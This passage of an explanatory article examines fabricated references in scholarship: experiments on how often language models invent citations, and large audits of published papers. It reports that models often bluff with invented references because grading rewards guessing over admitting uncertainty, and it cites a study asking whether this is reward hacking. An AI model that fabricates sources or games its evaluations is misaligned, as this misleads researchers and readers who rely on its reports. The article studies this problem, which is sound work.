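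In Greenberg's case, the claim reached most readers through reviews. Later authors distorted a 1980 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* even though they cited it directly and it was only five sentences long. In the letter, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University reported on 39,946 hospital patients. According to the text reproduced in Angry Bear's blog post *The Risk of Opioid Addiction*, 11,882 patients had received at least one narcotic, and there were four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among those with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. The patients had taken the drugs in hospital, so the result is little evidence of the risk to people who take them at home for months or years. The letter's title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

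In 2017 the same journal published an analysis by Leung and colleagues of how later authors had used the letter. The letter had been cited 608 times, according to Becker's *BMJ* editorial about their work. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72 per cent of the citing papers used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81 per cent did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. One author wrote that people with chronic pain and no history of drug abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction", according to CBS News.

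Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the painkiller OxyContin came on the market. The count cannot show how many prescriptions the letter influenced or whether doctors would have changed their practice without it. The journal attached an editor's note to the letter 37 years after printing it.

In all these cases, the damage came from repetition. Elsevier made up one article, and hundreds of authors cited it. Harzing could find 398 copies with one search because they were nearly identical. A language model can invent a different reference for every manuscript without an earlier error to copy, although later authors may copy those references too.

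## Experiments that ask language models for references

Researchers measure how often a language model invents references by asking it for some and looking them up. The fabrication rate is the share of those references that match no real work. Published rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model, the topic and the wording of the request.

### Why a model invents references

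Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analyzes one invented reference. Asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora. No such paper exists, but Chitturi and Raghunathan are real authors, another paper's title begins with "RFM and CLV", and the journal's name also comes from a genuine source. Each part is a likely continuation of the one before. For a famous paper, the most likely continuation is usually the true one because the same sequence of names and words appears many times in the training text, but most papers appear there rarely or not at all.

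Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only from its training text. They proved that a newly trained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in that text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

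The proof builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 in 100. In the same way, the number of facts that occur once indicates how many never occur at all, and on those the model can only guess. The full result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

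Here s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the second and third terms together subtract only about one percentage point. The last term, δ, measures the difference between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the training text. It is usually small after the first stage of training. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large.

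References are less arbitrary than birthdays, since a title hints at the field and the journal, but nobody can work out a co-author's name or a page number from the topic. The paper's closest example is a question about the title of Kalai's dissertation. Three chatbots gave three different titles, and all three got both the title and the year wrong.

If rarity is the cause, models should recall much-cited papers best, because other papers' reference lists repeat their details. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored every reference from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance, and fitted a formula to the scores of 16 models of known size:

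score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) in billions. S is the number of works on the topic, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters should score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on one with a thousand. The formula accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores.

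The papers that the models recalled correctly fit the same explanation. Their median citation count was 2,419 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The smallest models hardly recalled anything. One produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with varying years. Another used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics.

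Smith co-founded the company whose software checked the references, though the other four authors tested the software without using his ratings. Its results matched those of human reviewers in 94 per cent of cases, and it never classified an invented reference as real. A larger limitation is that the researchers could not see the training text, so they used the number of works on a topic as a stand-in for it.

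Niimi looked at citation counts directly, but with only 100 references, all in computer science. GPT-4.1 got 15 completely right and invented 17, and the rest were real papers with wrong details. Accuracy rose with citation count, and entries became nearly perfect at around 1,200 citations. By contrast, *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) found almost no difference in citation counts between papers that models answered questions about correctly and papers they got wrong. Answering a question about a paper is a different task from reproducing its entry, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

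### Why models seldom say that they don't know

Rarity explains why a model lacks the right reference, but not why it supplies a wrong one when it could decline. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, blame how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

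As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined how the references models give change during training. Naboulsi put 900 questions calling for papers or court cases to twelve versions of open models, saved at successive stages of training. On obscure works, the estimated chance that an answer contained an invented reference was 4.8 per cent for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7 per cent for the finished models. The base models' rate was low largely because they seldom gave references at all, and one did so in only 5 per cent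 of its answers.

The wording of the request also mattered. Asking for at least two citations raised the chance of an invented reference from 34 to 74 per cent in models trained beyond the base stage. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised it only to about 45 per cent. Across all twelve versions, telling the model that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing cut the share of answers with any reference from 68 to 32 per cent.

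It is less clear whether rewards caused the increase, and Naboulsi's own verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Most of the increase had already happened after the first stage of further training, when a model learns to imitate example answers but is not yet rewarded for preferred ones. Examples full of references could teach the same habit. Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be steepest for obscure works, where a model should be most likely to bluff, but it was not. Settling the question would require training the same model with different rewards.

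### Twenty-six models and 69 passages

Topaz and colleagues ran the broadest test of recent models. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers in ten fields, removed one reference from each and asked 26 models to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models, released by eight developers between March 2023 and May 2026, could not search the web. A reference counted as real if the paper existed, even if it was not the one removed.

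For 50 of the passages, the team's earlier audit had flagged the removed reference as fabricated. Some of these passages may make claims for which no real source exists, so they could be harder than average. When models invented a reference for them, it rarely matched the published one.

The researchers searched for every title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar and reviewed near matches by hand. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4 per cent named a paper that they could not find, which they counted as fabricated. Another 30.9 per cent named a real paper with a working identifier, and 12.0 per cent named a real paper without one. The remaining 1.7 per cent were refusals. A few of the papers counted as fabricated may exist outside the four databases.

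Readers can infer little about any particular model from the average, as the selected results show. The third column of figures excludes prompts that a model declined.

| Model and release date | Fabricated, all prompts | Declined | Fabricated, answered prompts | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 10.2% | 52.1% | 21.3% | 34.8% | 73.5% |
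| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 13.0% | 2.6% | 13.3% | 76.6% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 14.5% | 0.2% | 14.5% | 75.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 18.5% | 0.3% | 18.6% | 77.6% | 78.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | 32.7% | 14.9% | 38.4% | 34.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 61.2% | 0.1% | 61.3% | 24.2% | 53.9% |
| Mistral Small, March 2026 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 10.8% | 42.4% |
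| Ministral 3B, December 2025 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 98.4% | 0.0% | – |

Ten of the newer models did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest in the test. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 per cent of their answers, an apparent improvement, but about half of those fabrications came from Mistral Small. Model size probably explains much of this variation. When a developer had models of several sizes in the test, the smallest always named the fewest real papers with working identifiers, as the formula of Smith and colleagues would predict.

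Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate because it declined more than half the prompts, saying it could not supply reliable details. When only the prompts it answered are counted, it falls from first place to fourth. Which ranking is more useful depends on how an author uses the references. An author who pastes in whatever the model produces is safest with Opus 4.8, because a refusal adds no false references to the manuscript. An author who checks every reference gets more than twice as many real papers from Opus 4.6. The second ranking may also understate or overstate Opus 4.8's reliability, depending on whether it declined the harder passages.

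### Real papers with invented co-authors

Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the entry was often wrong. The journal was right in 97.1 per cent of these references and the year in 95.8 per cent, but the author list was right in only 51.7 per cent. In the wrong lists, the model had usually given the correct first author and made up the others. Topaz and colleagues did not count shortening the list with "et al." as an error.

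Only 14.9 per cent of all answers were right in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 54.6 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Opus 4.6 but got every field right in only 19.9 per cent of its answers, almost entirely because of errors in the author field.

In Niimi's sample, the accuracy of titles and first authors rose early with citation count, but co-authors were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. A likely reason, according to Niimi, is that blogs, lecture notes and the text of other papers often mention a paper's title and first author, while the full list of authors seldom appears outside reference lists. The model therefore gets many more chances to learn the first author's name than the fourth's.

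The larger test's 95.8 per cent accuracy for years covers only references with a working identifier, which the model must have recalled unusually well. Among real papers without one, it got the year right for 65.0 per cent. That is closer to Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 often got the year wrong even for famous papers.

### The same model in different tests

The first tests gave some reason for optimism. Walters and Wilder reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55 per cent of its references and the newer GPT-4 only 18 per cent, according to *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025). In 2024 Mugaanyi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 27.3 per cent of its references in the natural sciences and 23.4 per cent in the humanities, about half the rate reported in 2023.

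*GhostCite* asked 13 models for lists of papers in 40 areas of computer science. It requested 375,440 references and extracted 331,809 from the answers. Half of these were invalid, meaning that no title in the databases or on the web matched closely enough. The invalid share ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed 392, so few of them are likely to be false positives. Allowing online search in some runs made no consistent difference.

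Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. Depending on the model, between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent of the references failed to match a database record. But Naser's main rule required a score of 80 out of 100 for agreement in title, authors and year, and 58 per cent of the failures scored between 65 and 79. An AI system with web search checked 75 references from that band and judged 71 to be real. Counting the whole band as real lowers the range to between 9.3 and 23.8 per cent, which is closer to the share of references to works that do not exist.

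Several models took part in more than one of these tests:

| Model | Topaz and colleagues | *GhostCite* | Naser, strict rule | Naser, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 43.9% | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.1% | 45.8% | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.4% | – | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.4% | – | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.7% | – | 56.8% | 22.8% |
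| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.6% | 59.5% | – | – |

Even the ranking of models differs between studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 did far better than GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical passages but worse in Naser's audit. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) points out that studies differ in how they ask for references, which fields they check and what they count as a hallucination. The task probably matters most here. A model asked for papers on a broad topic can name the ones it recalls best, but a model filling a gap in a passage needs a source on one particular point. A model's fabrication rate on one kind of request therefore cannot be assumed to hold for another.

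The tests agree more closely on which requests are risky. In *GhostCite*, the average rate was 28.8 per cent for papers on computational linguistics and 80.2 per cent for papers on digital libraries. It was 27.6 per cent for references dated 2000 and 98.8 per cent for those dated 2025, a year that most of the models' training text barely covered. All ten of Naser's models also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. Naser reports rates of 74.1 and 55.0 per cent, respectively. Both are well above the audit's overall rate of 42 per cent, so they presumably cover only some of the prompts. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size.

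Linardon and colleagues looked for the same effect within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, two each on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, a less familiar condition in which people are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance. They requested about 2,000 words and at least 20 references per review, but the reviews ran to between 1,096 and 1,326 words, and one had only 17 references. The model invented 35 of the 176 references, or 20 per cent. The rate was 6 per cent for depression, 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder.

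For each condition, one review was a general overview and the other covered only digital treatments. For binge eating, the fabrication rate was 17 per cent in the general review and 46 per cent in the digital one. For body dysmorphic disorder, the digital review had the lower rate, with 4 of 17 references fabricated against 10 of 31 in the general review, a difference that could easily be chance. The team generated each review only once, so the contrast between depression and the other two conditions is the firmer result.

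Linardon and colleagues also found errors in the author lists of only 15 per cent of real references, compared with almost half in the 26-model test. The difference may arise because they counted a reference as real only if both its title and its authors closely matched a publication, so they may have classed some real papers with invented co-authors as fabricated.

Invented references also vary more than real ones when researchers repeat a request. In Naser's audit, 16.5 per cent of titles that only one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 95.6 per cent of those that three or more models produced. Many models have learned the same real papers but have no common source for invented ones. Agreement between models is therefore a useful check, though it favours papers that are already famous.

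Asking a model to judge references works much less well. *GhostCite* gave each of 13 models 100 entries, half of them valid, and asked which were valid. The models were right 38 per cent of the time on average, worse than chance. The most accurate, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56 per cent by rejecting 94 of the 100 entries.

### From the chatbot's answer to the printed page

Nearly all these experiments required the models to give references. When Naser put the same topics to the models without asking for references, their 3,030 answers contained no formal ones. How often a model invents references in practice therefore depends on how often authors ask for them. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of writing with a language model. These signs don't show whether an author used a chatbot to compile the reference list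 or to correct her English. Many authors also use chatbots that search the web, or newer models than Claude Opus 4.8, the most recent model in the test.

Most invented references evidently never reach print. The audit by Topaz's team classed about one published reference in 24,000 as fabricated, while the lowest rate in the 26-model test, 10.2 per cent, is more than 2,000 times higher. The gap exists partly because authors find most of their references themselves, and partly because authors or editors remove invented ones before publication. The audit will also have missed some fabricated references, which widens the gap. Experiments that end with the model's answer cannot show how much each cause contributes.

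## Audits of published papers

Researchers have to check the reference lists of finished papers to learn how many invented references reach print. Two teams released very large audits in May 2026. One estimated the number of non-existent references in four collections of papers, without identifying them individually. The other, led by Topaz, identified specific non-existent references in biomedical journals. Smaller teams have examined single fields and checked suspicious entries by hand.

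### 111 million references from four collections

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers took 1.47 million preprints from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 262,000 from bioRxiv, which covers the life sciences. Another 422,000 manuscripts came from SSRN, a server for working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The team also included 375,000 articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text biomedical papers, to see whether peer-reviewed journals had the same problem. These articles were a random tenth of the archive's papers from 2020 to 2025.

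A program searched for each reference's title in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It found 95.1 per cent of them, leaving about 5.5 million unmatched. The researchers checked some of these by hand and found that most either cited something other than an academic work or had a title that the software had misread. They therefore had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove the entries that did not look academic, which reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent. They then extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54 per cent, or about 1.7 million, unmatched.

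The last step was a search of Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had a clear record of the work, or if several papers had cited a work with that title. Under the second rule, real but obscure works can pass, but so can invented ones that several authors have cited. Since the program compared only titles, a real title with made-up authors also passed. Both choices lower the final count.

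Many of the references still unmatched are real. Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references in the years before chatbots to estimate how often the program fails on genuine references, instead of sorting the unmatched ones one by one. They counted only the increase since then, which is the excess rate.

Suppose an archive receives a million references a month. Before 2023 the program failed to match 6,000 of them, or 0.6 per cent, and now it fails to match 9,000, or 0.9 per cent. The excess rate is 0.3 per cent, which gives an estimated 3,000 fabricated references a month but doesn't identify which of the 9,000 are fabricated.

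In all four collections, the unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022, rose in 2023, and climbed most steeply from mid-2024. The first two columns of figures below are the team's estimates for August 2025, the last month covered. The third column, the second divided by the first, is the approximate number of references each collection received that month.

| Collection | Excess rate | Estimated fabricated references | References that month |
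|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 860,000 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 230,000 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 40,000 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 3,000,000 |

By this estimate, about one reference in 52 on SSRN was fabricated, compared with one in 370 in PubMed Central. But PubMed Central receives so many more references that it accounts for 64 per cent of the month's estimated 12,738 fabricated references.

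Zhao and colleagues' most widely quoted figure is 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. They had no data for the last four months of the year, so they assumed that the trends up to August continued until December. Their figure averages about 12,200 a month, slightly less than the August total, which is plausible because the numbers were rising that year.

Most of the 146,932 therefore comes from journal articles rather than preprints, and the journal figure is estimated from a sample. The team's tenth of PubMed Central contains an average of about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27 per cent of that is only about 700, so they must have multiplied the sample's result by roughly ten to reach 8,140. This is reasonable with a random sample, but it means that nobody has looked up most of the references behind the total.

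The method also assumes that the rate of ordinary failures would have stayed the same. If, for reasons unrelated to chatbots, authors had begun to cite more works that the databases lack, the method would count those references as fabricated. Zhao and colleagues tested the link to chatbots by using the wording of arXiv abstracts to estimate how much each subfield uses language models. Subfields with heavier use tended to have higher excess rates (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held between individual papers. Differences in estimated use account for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields, but a change in database coverage would not obviously produce this pattern.

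The rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where other studies have found that people often use language models to write.

### 4,046 fabricated references in biomedical journals

Topaz's team also used PubMed Central, but only the part with open-access licences. They covered papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, according to a press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where a co-author works. The 2,471,758 papers contained about 126 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

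Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the team started from each reference's identifier. CIDRAP reports that the system looked up the identifier in PubMed and Crossref and compared the record with the details printed in the paper. When the two differed, a series of filters, including a language model, removed harmless mismatches such as shortened titles. The system then searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If it found the article under another identifier, the team recorded a reference error. If it found the article in none of the four, the team classed the reference as fabricated, whether or not a language model had made it up.

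Topaz told 林 that false positives were the hardest technical problem. With 97.1 million references, a system that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 9,710 false alarms, more than twice the 4,046 fabricated references the team eventually reported. Human reviewers checked a set of the system's results and agreed with 91 per cent of them. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 would refer to real articles. Practical Neurology, a magazine for neurologists, points out that the reviewers did not measure how many fabricated references the system had missed. The true number could therefore be much higher than 4,046 but is unlikely to be much lower.

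These references appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose tenfold. In 2023 it was one in 2,828, and by 2025 it had reached one in 458. Among papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, it was one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers grew slightly faster, from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. Dividing this rate by the share of papers affected suggests that an affected paper contained an average of 1.1 fabricated references in 2023 and 1.6 in early 2026.

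Like Zhao and colleagues, Topaz's team found the sharpest rise from mid-2024. Topaz's team attributes the timing to publication delays, since language models became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and a paper typically appears 100 to 200 days after submission. That fits a rise in mid-2024 only if most authors took up the tools around the end of 2023. It also does not explain the preprints, which appear without that delay yet show the steepest growth from the same point. Zhao and colleagues suspect a change in the tools, from chatbots that polished text to assistants that search for literature and add references. Neither team tested its explanation. Topaz's team adds that paper mills may have become more active and that changes in which journals the archive indexes may have contributed.

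Review articles did worse than other papers, at 16.7 per 10,000 compared with 10.6. These figures probably count affected papers, since the whole audit averages 11.4 affected papers and 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000. In the interview with 林, Topaz gave two reasons for the difference: reviews have longer reference lists, and researchers often turn to AI to summarise a large literature. Longer lists alone could explain the difference. If reviews cite 57 per cent more works than other papers, they have about 57 per cent more chances to include a false one, even if their authors are just as careful. A rate per reference would show whether this is the whole explanation, but the published figures do not include one.

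### Smaller audits with checks by hand

Other teams audited literatures small enough for people to check every suspicious reference. Most found an affected share well above the one in 277 that Topaz's team found, though their definitions differ.

| Papers | What counts | Affected papers, earlier | Affected papers, latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,381 at eight AI and computer security conferences | Untraceable works and real works under a seriously wrong entry | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |
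| 17,842 at three conferences on language technology | Works that cannot be found, or entries with at least two key details wrong | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| 353 at four supercomputing conferences | Titles that do not exist at the place cited | None (2021) | 3.7% (2025) |
| 5,225 in computing education | Entries with demonstrably false details | None (2021–2024) | 14 papers (2025 and early 2026) |
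| More than 136,000 in a Dutch survey | Non-existent publications | 0.07% (2023) | 0.5% (2026) |
| More than 4,000 from five large publishers | Invalid references | – | About 1.6% (2025) |

*GhostCite* reports the largest of the computer science audits. Its software extracted 2.2 million references from papers published between 2020 and 2025 and flagged 2,530 for which it found no sufficiently similar title. Sixteen researchers spent about a month checking these. More than half, 1,301, were real, and another 490 pointed to websites, code and other non-academic sources. Of the remaining 739, the researchers identified 136 as real works with badly wrong details and could not trace the other 603.

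Chatbots are unlikely to have written some of the untraceable references. A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the researchers searched that conference's proceedings and found no such paper. A more typical recent case is a 2025 paper's citation of "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering*.

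The yearly share of affected papers at these conferences stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 per cent until 2024 and jumped in 2025. The researchers attribute the jump to AI agents that can write whole sections with little supervision, but they had no information on how the affected papers were written.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on natural language processing. They extracted 741,656 references and concentrated on those that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences, for which they had nearly complete catalogues. Their program could not match 4,104 references, in 2,950 papers, to the catalogues. The team then checked each of these papers by hand, stopping at the first hallucinated reference. They found 295 papers with at least one hallucinated reference, but did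 not count the total number of such references.

Of the 295 papers, 20 came from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half, 154, came from a single conference, EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7 per cent of all papers. At the two earlier conferences of 2025, about half of the affected papers were in workshops, smaller meetings attached to the conference. At EMNLP, 105 of the 154 were in the main programme or in Findings, its companion series. Within those two, papers on low-resource languages, the efficiency of language models and AI agents were affected at relatively high rates. Several of the worst-affected subject areas were new that year, and Sakai and colleagues suggest that organisers had trouble finding qualified reviewers for them.

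Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of the same four supercomputing conferences. Their program accepted only exact matches, so they had to check five to ten references per paper themselves, ignoring misspellings and small omissions. They found no "mysterious" references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread across 13 papers and all four conferences. Some of the 38 rephrase the title of a real paper, and others resemble no existing paper. The researchers also found 46 references in 2025, and none in 2021, in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. Finding no cases in 2021 is strong evidence of a change, but 13 papers are too few for a precise rate.

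One of the 38 shows that a title can appear online without a real paper behind it. The researchers found it on ResearchGate, a networking site where anybody can upload a manuscript. The text had bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and its figures were empty. The profile that uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline later added 40 similar papers.

In computing education, Denny and colleagues checked 113,588 references in papers published since 2021. They identified 464 candidates and, using a strict definition, classified 30 as hallucinated. Of these, 13 cite works that appear not to exist, and 17 combine a real title with false details, including at least one made-up author each. The field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, had three hallucinated references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026. When their matching program could not find a cited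 paper, the team investigated only if the reference seemed to cite a computing education venue, so they would have missed invented papers attributed to psychology or general education journals.

The weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School examined more than 136,000 articles. *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly*, in Delft University of Technology's newspaper Delta, reports that one article in 1,400 cited a non-existent publication in 2023 and one in 200 did in 2026. Almost every discipline had cases. Wageningen University had the most affected articles, but this count partly reflects how much a university publishes.

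In April 2026 *Nature* published an analysis it had carried out with the company Grounded AI. Morley (2026), who works at Grounded AI, lists the publishers covered in *Large scale hallucinated citation problem in published literature*: Springer, Elsevier, Wiley, Sage and Taylor & Francis. According to The Slop's news report *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*, the team analysed more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 of them. If the same proportion held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of that year, more than 110,000 would be affected.

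The estimate rests on only 65 cases, so sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 86,000 and 141,000. The bigger uncertainty is whether five large commercial publishers resemble the rest of scholarly publishing. *Nature*, as quoted by Price, concluded more cautiously that tens of thousands of publications "might include invalid references generated by AI".

### Few in each paper

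The distribution of the references is evidence that these figures don't all come from a small number of people producing worthless papers. Of the 2,810 papers that Topaz's team identified, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more. In *GhostCite*, nearly nine out of ten affected papers had only one invalid reference, and none had more than nine.

Zhao and colleagues compared papers with some, but at most a tenth, of their references unmatched and papers with at least half unmatched. On arXiv, the first group's share of papers grew by 3.6 percentage points and the second's by only 0.1. In PubMed Central, the increases were 1.4 and 0.02 points. The researchers conclude that "a few bad apples" cannot explain the rise and that many authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and invented references without checking all of them.

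This is convincing for journal articles but less so for SSRN, where the second group grew by two percentage points. That means one additional manuscript in 50 has at least half its references unmatched. If those manuscripts have reference lists of average length, they account for at least one percentage point of SSRN's excess rate of 1.91, so about half of the problem there could come from a small group of very bad manuscripts. Their share would be smaller if their lists are shorter than average.

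Heavily affected papers do turn up elsewhere. The surgical paper had 18 invented references out of 30, and Bienz and colleagues found a paper in which more than half of the references were mysterious. Seven of the 30 hallucinated references in computing education came from one paper, and *De Groene Amsterdammer* found 15 non-existent references in an article in the journal *Climate Risk Management*.

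Papers with fabricated references usually contain only one or two, so spot checks are unreliable. The median paper in the language technology audit has 39 references. If one is fabricated, an editor who looks up five at random has about a one in eight chance of finding it.

Sakai and colleagues found that the more references their software could not match in a paper, the more likely the paper was to contain a hallucinated one. Hallucinated references appeared in 5 per cent of papers with one unmatched reference, 61 per cent of those with four, and 100 per cent of those with nine or more. Misread titles and database gaps can also leave references unmatched, but they seldom affect four in the same list. However, 199 of the 295 affected papers had only one or two unmatched references, so a rule that ignored such papers would miss two thirds of the affected papers.

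### Who writes the affected papers

Zhao and colleagues are the only ones to have compared the authors systematically. Their method does not tell them which references are fabricated, so they could not simply draw up a list of offenders. Instead they gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being fabricated and a probability q of being an ordinary matching failure, with p + q = 1. In the example of the archive with 9,000 unmatched references, 3,000 of them in excess, p would be one third and q two thirds. References that the program had matched got zero for both. The researchers then fitted the equation

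y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is a characteristic of the citing author, such as the number of earlier papers. The terms γ and δ allow for differences between fields and between months, α is a constant, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, is the difference in y associated with a fabricated reference. The term θq accounts separately for any difference associated with ordinary failures, which might also be more common among inexperienced authors.

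The researchers measured experience by counting the papers that the last author, who in many fields is the senior member of the team, had published by the end of 2022. Compared with last authors on similar papers from the same field and time, those who cited fabricated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers on arXiv, 63 per cent fewer on bioRxiv and 73 per cent fewer on SSRN, but only 27 per cent fewer in PubMed Central. They were also more likely to have published nothing before. The results were similar for other positions in the author list, which matters because some fields list authors alphabetically.

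Papers by single authors and small teams had considerably higher rates of fabricated references than papers by large teams. A co-author who knows the literature might notice an invented title, but the data don't show whether this explains the difference.

By 2025 the less experienced authors had nearly caught up in output. Their yearly output relative to the comparison group had grown by a factor of 1.9 on arXiv, 2.2 on bioRxiv, 3.1 on SSRN and 1.3 in PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues read this as a sign that language models let inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. Some of the growth would have happened anyway, since a doctoral student who had published nothing in 2022 would normally have published something by 2025.

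Experienced researchers can also cite sources that do not exist. An emeritus professor of regional economics was near the top of the Dutch list, with more than twenty non-existent references in five recent articles. He told *De Groene Amsterdammer* that he felt somewhat duped by search engines.

Other academics told the magazine that they had not meant to cite anything false. They said they had asked a chatbot, for example, whether they had overlooked an important source. A postdoctoral researcher in Delft and first author on the *Climate Risk Management* article said that he had used AI to find more literature supporting certain claims and had not checked the results. These accounts fit the usual pattern of one or two invented references in an otherwise genuine list, although people caught with false references have a reason to call them accidents. The accounts also fit what researchers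 say when nobody has accused them. In *GhostCite*'s survey, 13 of 75 researchers who used AI tools said they cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

Few authors disclose using AI for references. All four supercomputing conferences required authors to declare any use of generative AI, but none of the audited papers acknowledged using it for references. One paper linked to a real source, and a tag at the end of the link showed that it had come from ChatGPT. Its authors had declared only that they used AI to correct their grammar.

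A few cases look more deliberate. Topaz's team found the same two core authors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as different as gene-editing diagnostics, AI-guided nanovaccines and gut bacteria. Two surgeons are unlikely to be experts in all of these, and the team considers the pattern consistent with a paper mill.

A journal's rate of fabricated references is only loosely related to its standing. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by how often their papers became highly cited. The rate was markedly higher in the lowest group than in the others, and markedly lower in the highest. In the middle groups it varied between 0.11 and 0.24 per cent and did not fall steadily as the journals' impact rose.

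## Why the audits disagree and how the new rate compares with the old

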